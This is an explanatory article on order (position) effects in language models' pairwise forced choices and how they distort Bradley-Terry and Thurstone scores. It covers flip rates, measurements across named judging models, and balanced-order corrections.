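# Order effects in language models' pairwise choices and what they do to fitted scores

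## From pairwise choices to scores

Researchers often ask a large language model to choose between two options, such as two answers to the same question, and repeat this over many pairs. They then convert the choices into one score per option, usually with the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model, which are both statistical models of paired comparison. The scores rank the options and measure how far apart they are.

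A model's choice often depends on where the prompt places each option. An *order effect*, or *position bias*, is a change in the probability of choosing an option that comes only from its position, or *slot*, in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described this bias and measured it by swapping two answers and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. Because the scores are computed only from the choices, a bias in the choices can also bias the scores.

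### Forced choices and their two uses

A *pairwise forced choice* is a prompt that shows two options and requires the model to name one of them. The template of Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looks like this when two outcomes from their list fill it, in both orders:

| | One order | The other order |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which implied state of the world would you prefer? | (the same) |
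| Option A | You receive a kayak. | You receive a horse. |
| Option B | You receive a horse. | You receive a kayak. |
| Instruction | Answer with only "A" or "B". | (the same) |

A model that prefers the horse should answer B on the left and A on the right. If it answers A both times, it has picked the kayak once and the horse once, so the pair is *order-inconsistent*.

One use of such choices is judging. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave judging models a news article with two summaries of it and told them to pick one even if the two seemed very close. Four systems had each summarised 200 articles, so each judge gave 2,400 verdicts to cover every pair in both orders. The same method can measure a property of texts. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues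 (2025) asked models which of two campaign advertisements was more negative towards the opponent, and used the choices to give each advertisement a negativity score.

The other use is to measure what the model itself prefers. Mazeika and colleagues collected choices among 500 outcomes, from small gifts to an asteroid impact, and read the fitted scores as the model's utilities. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same approach to 144 scenarios, presenting all 10,296 pairs ten times each and using the share of calls that chose an option to estimate the probability of choosing it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) combined both uses. The researchers fitted utilities from models' choices among outcomes, then had judges compare texts that the models wrote when the prize was a high-utility or a low-utility outcome. Researchers can compare a judge's ranking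 with human votes, but they have no such outside standard for a model's stated preferences and must rely on the choices alone.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives every option *i* a score sᵢ. The difference between two scores equals the *log-odds* of choosing one option over the other, that is, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

ln [ P(i over j) / P(j over i) ] = sᵢ − sⱼ

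Solving for the probability gives

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023).

Fitting works by maximum likelihood. For any trial set of scores, the formula assigns a probability to each verdict in the data. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities, and the fit searches for the scores that make it as large as possible. In practice one minimises the negative logarithm, called the log loss:

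loss = − Σ [ y · ln P(i over j) + (1 − y) · ln P(j over i) ]

The sum runs over all comparisons, and y is 1 if the model chose *i* and 0 if it chose *j*. A fractional y also works, such as 1/2 for a tie. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes fits that use the probability a judge assigns to each answer instead of its verdict.

At the best-fitting scores, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The scores therefore depend only on how often each pair was compared and how many comparisons each option won, not on which slot it won from. With two options, the score gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their wins, so 62 wins against 38 give a gap of ln(62/38), or about 0.49. An option that wins every comparison would get an infinite score, so analysts usually add a small penalty on large scores.

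Elo ratings, used in chess, express the same kind of gap in different units. The Elo formula uses powers of ten and a scale of 400, so one log-odds unit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

| Score gap (log-odds) | Elo points | Probability of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 87 | 62% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% |
| 3 | 521 | 95% |

Only the differences between scores have meaning. Adding 10 to every score changes no difference and hence no predicted probability, so the data cannot determine the overall level. Analysts set it by convention, either by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one option's score to zero. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. Utilities fitted to a language model's choices are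 ambiguous in the same way.

### The Thurstone model

The Thurstone model, from 1927, treats an option's utility as random. Each comparison takes one draw from each option's normal distribution, and the option with the higher draw wins. The *Thurstone score* μᵢ is the mean of option *i*'s distribution. If the draws are independent and vᵢ is the variance, then

P(i over j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(vᵢ + vⱼ) )

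where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

In the simpler version, all options share one variance. Setting it to one half makes the denominator 1, and the probability becomes Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. In Cattelan's example, 303 students in Vienna compared universities for a semester abroad. London scored 0.982 and Paris 0.561, so the predicted probability of preferring London is Φ(0.421), or 0.66. The raw counts were 186 for London, 91 for Paris and 26 undecided. Splitting the undecided students evenly also gives London a share of 0.66.

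Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit very similarly, though their units differ. A gap of 0.5 in log-odds corresponds to about 0.31 on this Thurstone scale, since both give a 62% chance of choosing the better option.

Mazeika and colleagues use the version with a separate variance for every option, so a gap in means no longer fixes the probability. With a gap of 0.5, the option with the higher mean is chosen 69% of the time if both variances are one half, but 60% if both are 2. A nearly even split between two options can therefore come from close means or from large variances, and distinguishing these requires each option's results against all the others. This version also leaves the unit of measurement open, because doubling all means and standard deviations changes no prediction.

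### The position effect

One extra number in the Bradley-Terry formula describes an order effect:

log-odds of choosing the first-shown option = s(first) − s(second) + b

This is the *position effect* b. A positive b favours the first slot and a negative b the second. Statisticians have fitted terms like this for decades, and *DIAL* (2026) traces them to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. Using a single b assumes that the preference for the first-shown option is constant, whatever the options are. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) states this assumption explicitly.

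Log-odds are hard to picture, so it helps to ask what b does to a pair of equally good options. The *first-slot preference* D is the probability of choosing the first slot minus the probability of choosing the second in that case. The first has probability 1/(1 + e^−b) and the second has the remainder, and the difference simplifies to

D = tanh(b/2)

as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive. D runs from −1 (always the second slot) to 1 (always the first). A judge that takes the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8, and its b is ln 9, about 2.2.

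Now take two options with a true score gap d = 0.5, and a model with b = 1. For equally good options this model would choose the first slot 73% of the time, so D is 0.46. Without any order effect it would choose the better option 62% of the time. With the order effect, the result depends on the prompt:

- Better option first: the log-odds in its favour are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the model chooses it about 82% of the time.
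- Better option second: the log-odds in favour of the first-shown, worse option are −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. The model chooses the worse option 62% of the time and the better one 38%.

The position effect is twice the true gap here, so the worse option wins most comparisons in which it comes first. The same b matters much less when the true gap is larger. With d = 3, the better option wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 88% when it comes second.

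### Why the flip rate is a poor measure of b

Studies often report something that is easier to count. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs, shown in both orders, that are order-inconsistent. (Usage varies. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, calls "flip rate" the share of repeated trials that depart from the majority verdict, and randomises the order across trials, so that figure mixes the order effect with random variation.)

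Suppose the model answers once in each order and the two answers are independent. An order-inconsistent pair arises if the model picks the first slot twice or the second slot twice. In the running example this has probability 0.82 × 0.62 + 0.18 × 0.38, or about 58%. The same calculation for other gaps shows how loosely the flip rate tracks b:

| True gap d | Flip rate, b = 0 | Flip rate, b = 1 | Flip rate, b = 1, no random variation |
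|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 61% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 58% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 9% | 13% | 0% |

Removing the entire order effect from the running example lowers the flip rate only from 58% to 47%. Widening the gap to 3 without changing b lowers it to 13%. The last column describes a model that always gives its more probable answer. This model flips on exactly the pairs whose gap is smaller than the position effect, so its flip rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on which pairs the researcher chose.

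Some data show that order matters more when the two options are close in quality, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judging models and found that verdicts were more likely to stay the same after the order was swapped when the quality gap was larger. But they computed the gap from the same verdicts and counted order-inconsistent pairs as ties, which shrinks the measured gap where flips are common, so part of the link comes from how they measured the gap. Zarei and colleagues instead measured how similar the two texts were, and found almost the same average similarity for pairs whose verdicts flipped (0.876) as for the rest (0.868). However, all their summaries were near-paraphrases of one another, and two similar texts can still differ in quality.

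Random variation between calls also causes flips. If b is zero, the order of the options has no effect, and the flip rate equals the rate at which two identical calls disagree. That rate is a baseline for the flip rate, and it varies widely between models. When Zarei and colleagues repeated identical forced-choice prompts, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, changed 1.6% of its verdicts. Its flip rate on the same articles was about 46%, so hardly any of those flips can be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, changed 14.9% of its verdicts and had a flip rate between 21% and 26%. With that much random variation, it would flip on about 15% of pairs even if order had no effect.

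Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output, but setting it to 0 does not reliably remove the variation. GPT-OSS-120b ran at temperature 0 in these tests, and in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), judges with a fixed model version and temperature 0 still changed some verdicts between runs.

Zarei and colleagues also give a formula for the distortion. If a share B of pairs would flip without noise, and each verdict then reverses independently with probability p, the observed share is

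B′ = B · [ (1 − p)² + p² ] + (1 − B) · 2p(1 − p)

For any p between 0 and 1, this rate is closer to 50% than B is, unless B is already 50%. With p = 0.1, a rate of 10% becomes 24%, and 80% becomes 69%. The formula holds only if the reversals are independent, and those caused by a change of prompt are not. When the researchers added a tie option, DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used it, but its flip rate with the article placed first went to 69.8%, compared with the formula's prediction of 52.0%, because the new wording had shifted the model's preference between the slots.

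Stable answers don't show that the order effect is small either, because a model that always picks the first slot gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found two judges in commercial use that had both test–retest reliability above 0.95 and severe position bias.

Splitting the flips by direction helps separate the order effect from random variation. Random variation alone produces as many pairs with the first slot chosen twice as with the second chosen twice, so subtracting one share from the other cancels it. In the running example, the difference is 51% minus 7%, or 44 points. This difference equals D when the options are equally good, but it shrinks as they move apart, to 10 points at d = 3, so recovering b from it requires knowing the gaps in quality between options.

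### The corrections in use

The most common correction is to use a *balanced order*, showing each pair equally often in both orders, and average each option's wins or choice probabilities over the two. Mazeika and colleagues pool the counts from both orders, and Licht and colleagues average the probabilities. When the model's choice changes with the order, other researchers treat the pair as a tie, usually counted as half a win for each option, or drop it. Researchers can also keep track of which option came first and estimate b together with the scores.

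## Which position models favour, and how strongly

The size of the position bias depends on the model and the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) and *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (Peiyi Wang and colleagues, 2023) were the first to report this bias in judging models. According to Zarei and colleagues, judges in that early work mostly favoured the answer shown first. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, some models favour the first answer, some favour the second, and some switch between them when the prompt changes.

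### Nearly identical stories

In April 2026, Lech Mazur (@LechMazur, 2026) announced on X a benchmark for measuring order effects. A judging model reads two lightly edited versions of the same short story, rates each from 1 to 7, and either picks the better one or declines to pick. It then repeats the task with the order swapped. In the first release, models picked the first story shown 63% of the time on average, and the median model changed its pick after the swap on 45% of the pairs it decided. In an updated version with 193 story pairs and 36 models, these two figures are 64.3% and 41.3%.

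The first-slot rate is better evidence of an order effect than the flip rate. When every pair appears in both orders, a model with no order effect picks the first slot half the time, however noisy its answers are and however much the stories differ, but a flip rate of 41% could come from random variation alone. If the two versions of a story are equally good, a first-slot rate of 64.3% corresponds to a b of about 0.59, a little over half the value in the running example.

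Models varied widely around the average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest flip rate in the first release, at 66%. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest, at 20%, but it reached a decision on only 55% of the pairs. Its rate is therefore not comparable with one from a forced-choice study, where it would have had to decide on every pair. Most models rated the first story higher, by 0.26 points on average, but Mistral Large 3 clearly rated the second one higher.

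### Comparing studies by the direction of their flips

The flip rate depends on how far apart the options are, and so does the difference between first-slot and second-slot flips. Their ratio does not, provided that b is constant and the model's two answers on a pair are independent. The odds of choosing the first slot are e^(d+b) when the better option comes first and e^(−d+b) when it comes second. Multiplying them gives

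P(first slot twice) / P(second slot twice) = e^(d+b) · e^(−d+b) = e^(2b)

The gap d cancels, so b is half the natural logarithm of the ratio. In the running example, the two shares are 51% and 7%, and the ratio is about 7.4, or e², which recovers b = 1.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated the position effect of three judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people have also rated. The judges read the source text and then two summaries, in both orders, and answered A, B or tie. The paper's bias parameter is half of b as defined here, so the table shows double the paper's estimates, along with the value of b calculated from the ratio of the flips.

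| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | b from the ratio | b estimated by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.16 | −1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −3.3 | −4.7 |

All three models favour the second slot, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o-mini's effect is about as large as the running example's, but with the opposite sign. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, picked the second slot on all but one of the 795 pairs where it chose the same slot twice. If two summaries are equally good, b = −4.7 means it would pick the first about 1% of the time when it names a winner. The exact value is uncertain because the ratio depends on that single pair.

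Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively insensitive to position because the credible interval around its estimate includes zero. But the counts, 38 to 68, suggest a small lean, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about once in 200 tries.

Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved quite differently in another test. The software package pairwiseLLM uses language models to compare pieces of student writing, and pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* documents a trial on 20 short texts graded from 1 to 20. Each model compared all 190 pairs in both orders and had to name a winner. The documentation gives the share of consistent pairs and the share of first-slot choices, and together these determine the number of flips in each direction. For the first of its five prompt templates, they are:

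| Model | Without reasoning: first slot twice / second slot twice | With reasoning: first slot twice / second slot twice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 / 8 | 6 / 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 / 9 | 6 / 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 22 | 1 / 21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 / 12 | 0 / 27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 / 10 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 31 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 / 10 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 30 / 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 11 / 3 |
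| Kimi K2 | 2 / 19 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 / 33 | – |

Without reasoning, Haiku flipped on 22 pairs, and 14 of those flips went to the first slot. The wide range of quality among the texts can explain why it flipped so rarely, but not why most flips went to the first slot. If b were still −4.7, nearly all 22 would have gone to the second. So a position effect measured for a model in one setting may not hold in another. The two settings differ in several ways, including the texts, the labels and the tie option, and the results don't show which of these matters.

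The template's instruction not to default to the first sample may also have pushed some models towards the second.

The package's significance test misses some of these leans. It checks whether the share of first-slot choices among all 380 answers differs from one half. Every consistent pair adds one first-slot and one second-slot choice, which pulls that share toward one half. For Kimi K2, the test gives a p-value of 0.09, while a test of only the flips, which split 2 to 19, gives about 0.0002.

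### Moving the article changes the favoured slot

Zarei and colleagues put the article before the two summaries in one version of the prompt and after them in the other, keeping the judges and summaries the same. The table gives shares of each judge's 1,200 pairs under forced choice, and its last column is again half the logarithm of the ratio.

| Judge | Position of the article | Flip rate | First slot twice | Second slot twice | b from the ratio |
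|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 53.2% | 52.3% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| | after | 32.7% | 7.2% | 25.5% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 28.0% | 10.7% | 17.3% | −0.2 |
| | after | 45.9% | 10.2% | 35.8% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 27.1% | 15.4% | 11.7% | 0.1 |
| | after | 48.6% | 8.4% | 40.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 25.2% | 19.3% | 5.9% | 0.6 |
| | after | 23.7% | 11.3% | 12.3% | 0.0 |

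Moving the article changed DeepSeek-V3.1's position preference the most. With the article first, nearly all its flips went to the first summary, and with the article last, most went to the second. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, though GPT-OSS-120b did so only slightly with the article last. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. Neither layout gave a lower flip rate for every judge.

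Judges do not always favour the summary next to the article, however. The prompt in *BayesJudge* also placed the source text first, next to the first summary, but all three judges favoured the second. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, which leaned towards the second summary in both when the source came first. One difference between the prompts is that Zhang and colleagues put the instructions before the texts, so the judge read the second summary last, while Zarei and colleagues asked their question after the texts. Neither study tested whether this difference affects the judges' choices.

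Small changes of wording can also reverse which position a model favours. When the article came last, GPT-4o-mini chose the first slot in 37.2% of its verdicts. Adding an "Equal" option to the prompt raised that share to 59.5%, though the model used the option in only 0.5% of its verdicts.

The same data show that b can vary between pairs under a single prompt. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini chose the second slot in both orders on 35.8% of pairs and the first slot in both orders on 10.2%. If b were the same negative number for every pair, the judge could choose the first slot in both orders only by giving its less probable answer at least once. To do this on 10% of pairs, it would have to contradict itself on at least 5% of identical repeated prompts, but it did so on only 1.6% in the repeated runs.

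Random variation is therefore too small to explain the flips towards the first slot. GPT-4o-mini must favour the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, so the values of b in the table are rough averages across pairs. Yin and colleagues likewise found that the favoured slot can depend on how good the options are.

### Position or label?

In most prompts, the first option is labelled A and the second B, so a judge that prefers the second slot gives the same answers as one that prefers the letter B. Swapping the options doesn't distinguish the two preferences, because the letters stay with the slots.

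To separate the two, a researcher would also have to show prompts in which the first option is called B. Let p be the pull of the first slot and l the pull of the letter A, both in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing the first-shown option are then

- s(first) − s(second) + p + l, if the first option is called A
- s(first) − s(second) + p − l, if the first option is called B

Half the difference between the two is l. With the usual labels, only the sum p + l is identifiable, and b measures this sum.

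In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project reports that eight models chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Replacing the letters with labels that have no natural order, such as "ID_123" or a symbol, reduced the preference by 4 to 7 percentage points, which would leave 54% to 57%. On these figures, the labels would account for between a third and two thirds of the preference for B above 50%, and position or other features of the prompt for the rest.

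This is only a rough estimate, because the 61% is an average over models with different biases and the new labels may also bias the choice. Padolsey reports no condition in which the first option was called B, which would have measured the effects of position and label directly. Minor changes, such as writing "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Response A" and "Response B", shifted the preference by 5 to 10 points or more, as much as removing the letters did.

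Telling the models to avoid position bias did not reliably help. With labels like "(A)" and "(B)", this instruction increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points, and its effect differed with other labels.

Zarei and colleagues provide separate evidence that labels are not the whole explanation. In both of their layouts, the first summary was labelled A and the second B, so a fixed preference for one letter would have favoured the same position in both. But DeepSeek-V3.1 switched from favouring the first summary to favouring the second when the article moved.

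The distinction between position and label effects matters less for fitting scores than for writing prompts. If each position keeps its letter when the options are swapped, the swap reverses both effects together, and the corrections treat them as one effect.

### Larger models

A small model can have a much larger order effect than a strong one. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much the probability a judge assigned to an answer changed when the order was swapped. On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 answer pairs with known preferences, the average change was about 9 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 33 to 36 points for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

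Among large models, size is a poor predictor of how strongly order affects choices. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-OSS-120b, yet it had the higher flip rate in both layouts. In the pairwiseLLM trial, Claude Opus 4.5 is the largest of the three Claude models and the only one with a clear lean. GPT-5.4 was among the most capable models that Mazur tested and had the highest flip rate. Padolsey found that models from the same family tend to have similar biases, but the Claude models in the pairwiseLLM trial did not.

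In more than 150,000 evaluations, Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends on the judge, the task and the answers being compared. Reports of a model's bias should therefore state the task and prompt used.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking a judge to reason first does not reliably reduce the order effect, and it can make the effect larger on individual pairs. Wang and colleagues compared verdicts given with and without a short written explanation first. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average change after a swap was 8.6 points with the explanation and 8.7 without. The mean squared change, which gives more weight to large shifts, was 0.083 with the explanation and 0.037 without.

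The two averages are close because the shifts were fewer but larger when GPT-4o wrote an explanation. It then usually gave one answer nearly all the probability, so the order either had almost no effect or reversed the verdict completely. Without an explanation, the order changed more of the probabilities, but by smaller amounts. The researchers attribute this difference to the judge assigning nearly all the probability to the answer that its one-line argument supports. An analyst who fits scores to probabilities can use the smaller shifts, but they don't show in a verdict of A or B.

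In the pairwiseLLM trial, turning on reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's flips from 20 to 13 but raised GPT-5.1's from 14 to 27, and all 27 favoured the second slot. The Claude models also ran at a higher temperature when reasoning, so their comparisons mix the effect of reasoning with more random variation.

Zarei and colleagues tested a more structured form of reasoning, in which the judge first analysed each summary on its own, without naming a winner. Given these analyses, it then compared the two summaries on informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency. Under forced choice, the added step lowered the flip rate in five of eight settings and raised it in three. The rate fell from 82.2% to 63.2% for GPT-4o-mini when the article came last, but rose from 32.8% to 40.9% for GPT-OSS-120b when the article came first.

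The researchers estimated how much a different wording can change the results in each setting, and only three of the eight changes exceed that variation. All three are reductions, one for GPT-4o-mini and two for GPT-5-mini. This suggests that separate analyses help some judges, although the flip rates in these three settings were still between 27% and 62%.

### How close the options are

Models flip more often in studies where the options are nearly equal. Zarei and colleagues found flip rates of 24% to 53% for near-paraphrases of equal length, and the median in Mazur's benchmark of edited stories is 41%. In the pairwiseLLM trial, where the texts ranged from three simple sentences to a dense academic paragraph, models flipped on only 6% to 18% of pairs. A constant position effect b would produce this pattern, so the lower flip rates are not evidence that position has a weaker effect when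 the texts differ more.

Within a single study, textual similarity predicts flips poorly. The difference in average similarity that Zarei and colleagues found between flipped and consistent pairs was about a tenth of a standard deviation. In three of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the flipped pairs were actually less similar than the consistent ones. A second measure, which compared the sentences' structure, such as who did what to whom, was also nearly the same for both groups (0.375 against 0.371).

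The researchers think that position decides the verdict when the judge can barely tell the summaries apart in quality, and that nearly all their pairs were of this kind. That would explain why similarity didn't distinguish the flipped pairs from the rest. But they had no independent measure of quality, so they could not check whether the flipped pairs were the closest in quality. The grades in the pairwiseLLM trial would allow such a check, since the texts in a pair differ by 1 to 19 grades, but the published summary does not break the flips down by grade.

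## What happens to scores when the order is not balanced

Ignoring a position effect distorts scores most when some options appear first more often than others. The Bradley-Terry fit does not account for position, so wins that an option got only because of its position raise its score. Options that appear first more often get scores that are too high if b is positive and too low if b is negative.

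### Two options

In the running example (d = 0.5, b = 1), the model chooses the better option 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. If the better option comes first in a share q of the comparisons, its overall win rate is

P = 0.82q + 0.38(1 − q)

and the fitted gap is ln[P/(1 − P)]. Without an order effect, the win rate would be 62% and the gap 0.5, or 87 Elo points.

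| Better option first in | Win rate | Fitted gap | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of comparisons | 82% | 1.5 | 261 |
| 75% | 71% | 0.88 | 154 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.40 | 69 |
| 25% | 49% | −0.05 | −9 |
| 0% | 38% | −0.5 | −87 |

The fitted gap is exactly d + b when the better option always comes first and d − b when it always comes second. Order alone can therefore move the fitted gap by 2b, which is four times the true gap in this example. The ranking reverses when the better option comes first in fewer than about 28% of the comparisons. Even in the balanced row, the fitted gap is slightly below 0.5, because averaging over orders shrinks it.

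More data doesn't fix this. With 10,000 comparisons and the better option first in 75% of them, a 95% confidence interval would be narrow, from about 0.84 to 0.93, and would exclude the true value.

An effect of this size is realistic. In Yagubyan's test, the answer that GPT-4o-mini saw first won the majority of trials on 21 of 29 questions. If one system had supplied all the first answers, that 21-to-8 count would have put its fitted score ln(21/8), or 0.97, above its rival's. The first answer won less often with GPT-4.1-mini, on 17 of 29 questions, and a sample this small can't distinguish that from an even split.

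Liu and colleagues calculate the effect of a milder imbalance across many pairs. Their judge has b = 1 and compares pairs of answers whose quality gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the better answer first in 40% of comparisons. They hold the answers' scores fixed and fit the *judge sensitivity*, a multiplier for how strongly the judge's choices respond to score gaps. Its true value is 1, but a fit without a position term gives 0.528, so the judge seems about half as responsive to quality as it is.

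Repeating the calculation with a balanced order gives about 0.80, and putting the better answer first in 60% of comparisons gives about 1.08. The 1.08 is nearly right only because the imbalance inflates the gaps, which offsets the compression from averaging over orders. In this example, changing how often the better answer comes first from 50% to 40% or 60% affects the result more than the compression does.

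### A fixed list

Suppose a researcher compares every pair from a list of n options and always shows the earlier one first. A script that loops over all pairs does this unless it shuffles the order within each pair. Option k is then shown first against the n − k options after it and second against the k − 1 before it.

When the options are nearly equal, one unit of log-odds changes a choice probability by about a quarter. Position therefore adds about b/4 to an option's expected wins each time it comes first, and subtracts as much each time it comes second. For option k, the total is

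(b/4) · [(n − k) − (k − 1)] = (b/4)(n + 1 − 2k)

The fit has to reproduce these extra wins by changing the scores. If the scores sum to zero, raising option k's score by δₖ, with the other shifts also in place, adds nδₖ/4 to its predicted wins. Setting the two quantities equal gives

δₖ = b(n + 1 − 2k)/n

With n = 10 and b = 1, the linear approximation raises the first option's score by 0.9 and lowers the last option's by 0.9, moving them 1.8 log-odds apart. If all ten options are equally good, the first wins 6.6 of its nine comparisons on average and the last wins 2.4. Solving the full likelihood equations gives a gap of about 1.9. The gap grows with the length of the list but stays below 2b in the approximation.

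The fitted scores of neighbouring options on the list move only 0.2 apart, even though position adds one unit of log-odds to their direct comparison. That comparison is only one of nine for each option, and position affects both options in the same way in the other eight. Options 4 and 5, for example, both come second against options 1 to 3 and first against options 6 to 10. The error grows with distance on the list, so an option that is 0.5 worse than another will get a higher score if it is listed three or more places earlier.

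The effect of an unbalanced order on the ranking depends on how the researcher arranged the list. The scores exaggerate the differences between options if the best ones come first, and shrink or reverse them if the best ones come last. An alphabetical list produces errors that are unrelated to quality but look like real differences, and repeating the experiment with the same list reproduces them. Running all the pairs again with the list reversed would balance the design.

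The sign of the error also depends on the judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* estimates a position effect of 1.08 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and −1.30 for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. On a ten-option list, Qwen's effect would push the top of the list about 1.9 log-odds above the bottom, and Gemini's would push it about 2.3 below.

### A common baseline

Some evaluations compare each candidate only with one fixed baseline, such as an older model. If the baseline always comes first, the log-odds of choosing it over candidate i are s₀ − sᵢ + b, where s₀ is the baseline's true score. The fitted gap is therefore

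fitted (sᵢ − s₀) = true (sᵢ − s₀) − b

With one judge and a constant b, every candidate's score falls by the same amount relative to the baseline. The ranking of the candidates and the gaps between them stay exactly correct, even when the order effect is large. The fit does not compress the gaps, because it never averages over two orders.

But comparisons with the baseline are wrong. Suppose two candidates are 0.5 and 1.5 better than the baseline. With b = 1, their fitted gaps to it are −0.5 and 0.5, and their win rates against it are 38% and 62% instead of 62% and 82%. The candidates are still 1 apart, but the weaker one now scores below the baseline even though it is better. This error can't be detected from the comparisons, because a stronger baseline and a larger b lead to the same predicted win rates.

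The ranking can also be wrong if b varies among the candidates. Suppose two candidates are exactly as good as the baseline, but a judge with b = 1 evaluates the first and a judge with b = −1 evaluates the second. The first wins 27% of its comparisons and the second wins 73%, so their fitted scores differ by 2. If both judges evaluated both candidates equally often, the pooled scores would at least rank the candidates correctly.

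Changing the prompt partway through an evaluation can have the same effect. In tests by Zarei and colleagues, moving the article from before the summaries to after them changed DeepSeek-V3.1's b from about 2.0 to −0.6. On a leaderboard with the baseline always first, candidates added after such a change would gain about 2.6 log-odds over those added before it. An order effect that varies from pair to pair, as GPT-4o-mini's did in the same study, could distort the ranking even with one judge and one prompt.

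### The general first-order result

Liu and colleagues derive a general formula for the shift in fitted scores and judge sensitivities when a fit leaves out the position effect. For a single judge with its sensitivity fixed at 1, the formula reduces to

shift in scores ≈ b · H⁻¹B, with H = Σ w x xᵀ and B = Σ w x

The sums run over all comparisons. The vector x has a 1 for the option shown first, a −1 for the option shown second and zeros elsewhere. The weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge would choose the first-shown option if b were zero. The weight is largest for evenly matched options because their choice probabilities respond most to a change in log-odds. H is invertible once the analyst fixes the overall score level. The formula for the fixed list is the special case in which all options are equal, so every w is one quarter.

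To first order, the shift is proportional to b, and a balanced order removes this part. Swapping two options turns x into −x but leaves w unchanged, because p(1 − p) is the same for p and 1 − p. If each pair appears equally often in both orders, its contributions to B from the two orders therefore cancel, leaving only terms of order b² and higher.

The difference matters most for small effects. If b is 0.5 instead of 1 in the running example, the error falls from 1 to 0.5 when the better option is always first, and from about 0.10 to 0.03 when the order is balanced.

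Statisticians met the same problem in sport, where teams tend to do better at home. *Lower Bounds on the Bayes Risk of the Bayesian BTL Model* (2017) studies a Bradley-Terry model with a home advantage, which corresponds to the effect of being in the first slot. The paper derives a lower bound on the error of any estimate of the teams' strengths, and uses it to argue that each pair of teams must play equally often at each team's ground to cancel the home advantage.

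Choosing the order by a coin flip for each comparison achieves this balance on average, but in any one experiment some options will still come first more often by chance. With ten options, one comparison per pair and b = 1, the linear approximation gives a typical error of about 0.45 in the gap between two options' scores from this chance imbalance. This error is part of the ordinary sampling error and shrinks as comparisons accumulate, unlike the error from a fixed list.

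### Why equal slot totals are not enough

Liu and colleagues point out that order effects have to cancel within each judge and each pair, so they may not cancel even if each option came first equally often overall.

The order must be balanced for each judge, not just across all judges. Suppose options A and B are equally good. One judge favours the first option (b = 1) and always sees A first, while another favours the second option (b = −1) and always sees B first. If they make the same number of comparisons, each option comes first half the time, but A wins 73% of the comparisons with each judge. The fitted gap is 1, the same as if a single judge with b = 1 had always seen A first.

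Totals can mislead with a single judge too. Suppose A and B are equally good, C is 3 log-odds worse than either, and b = 1. The judge sees each pair in one order only:

| Shown first | Shown second | First option's win rate without an order effect | With b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 50% | 73% |
| B | C | 95% | 98% |
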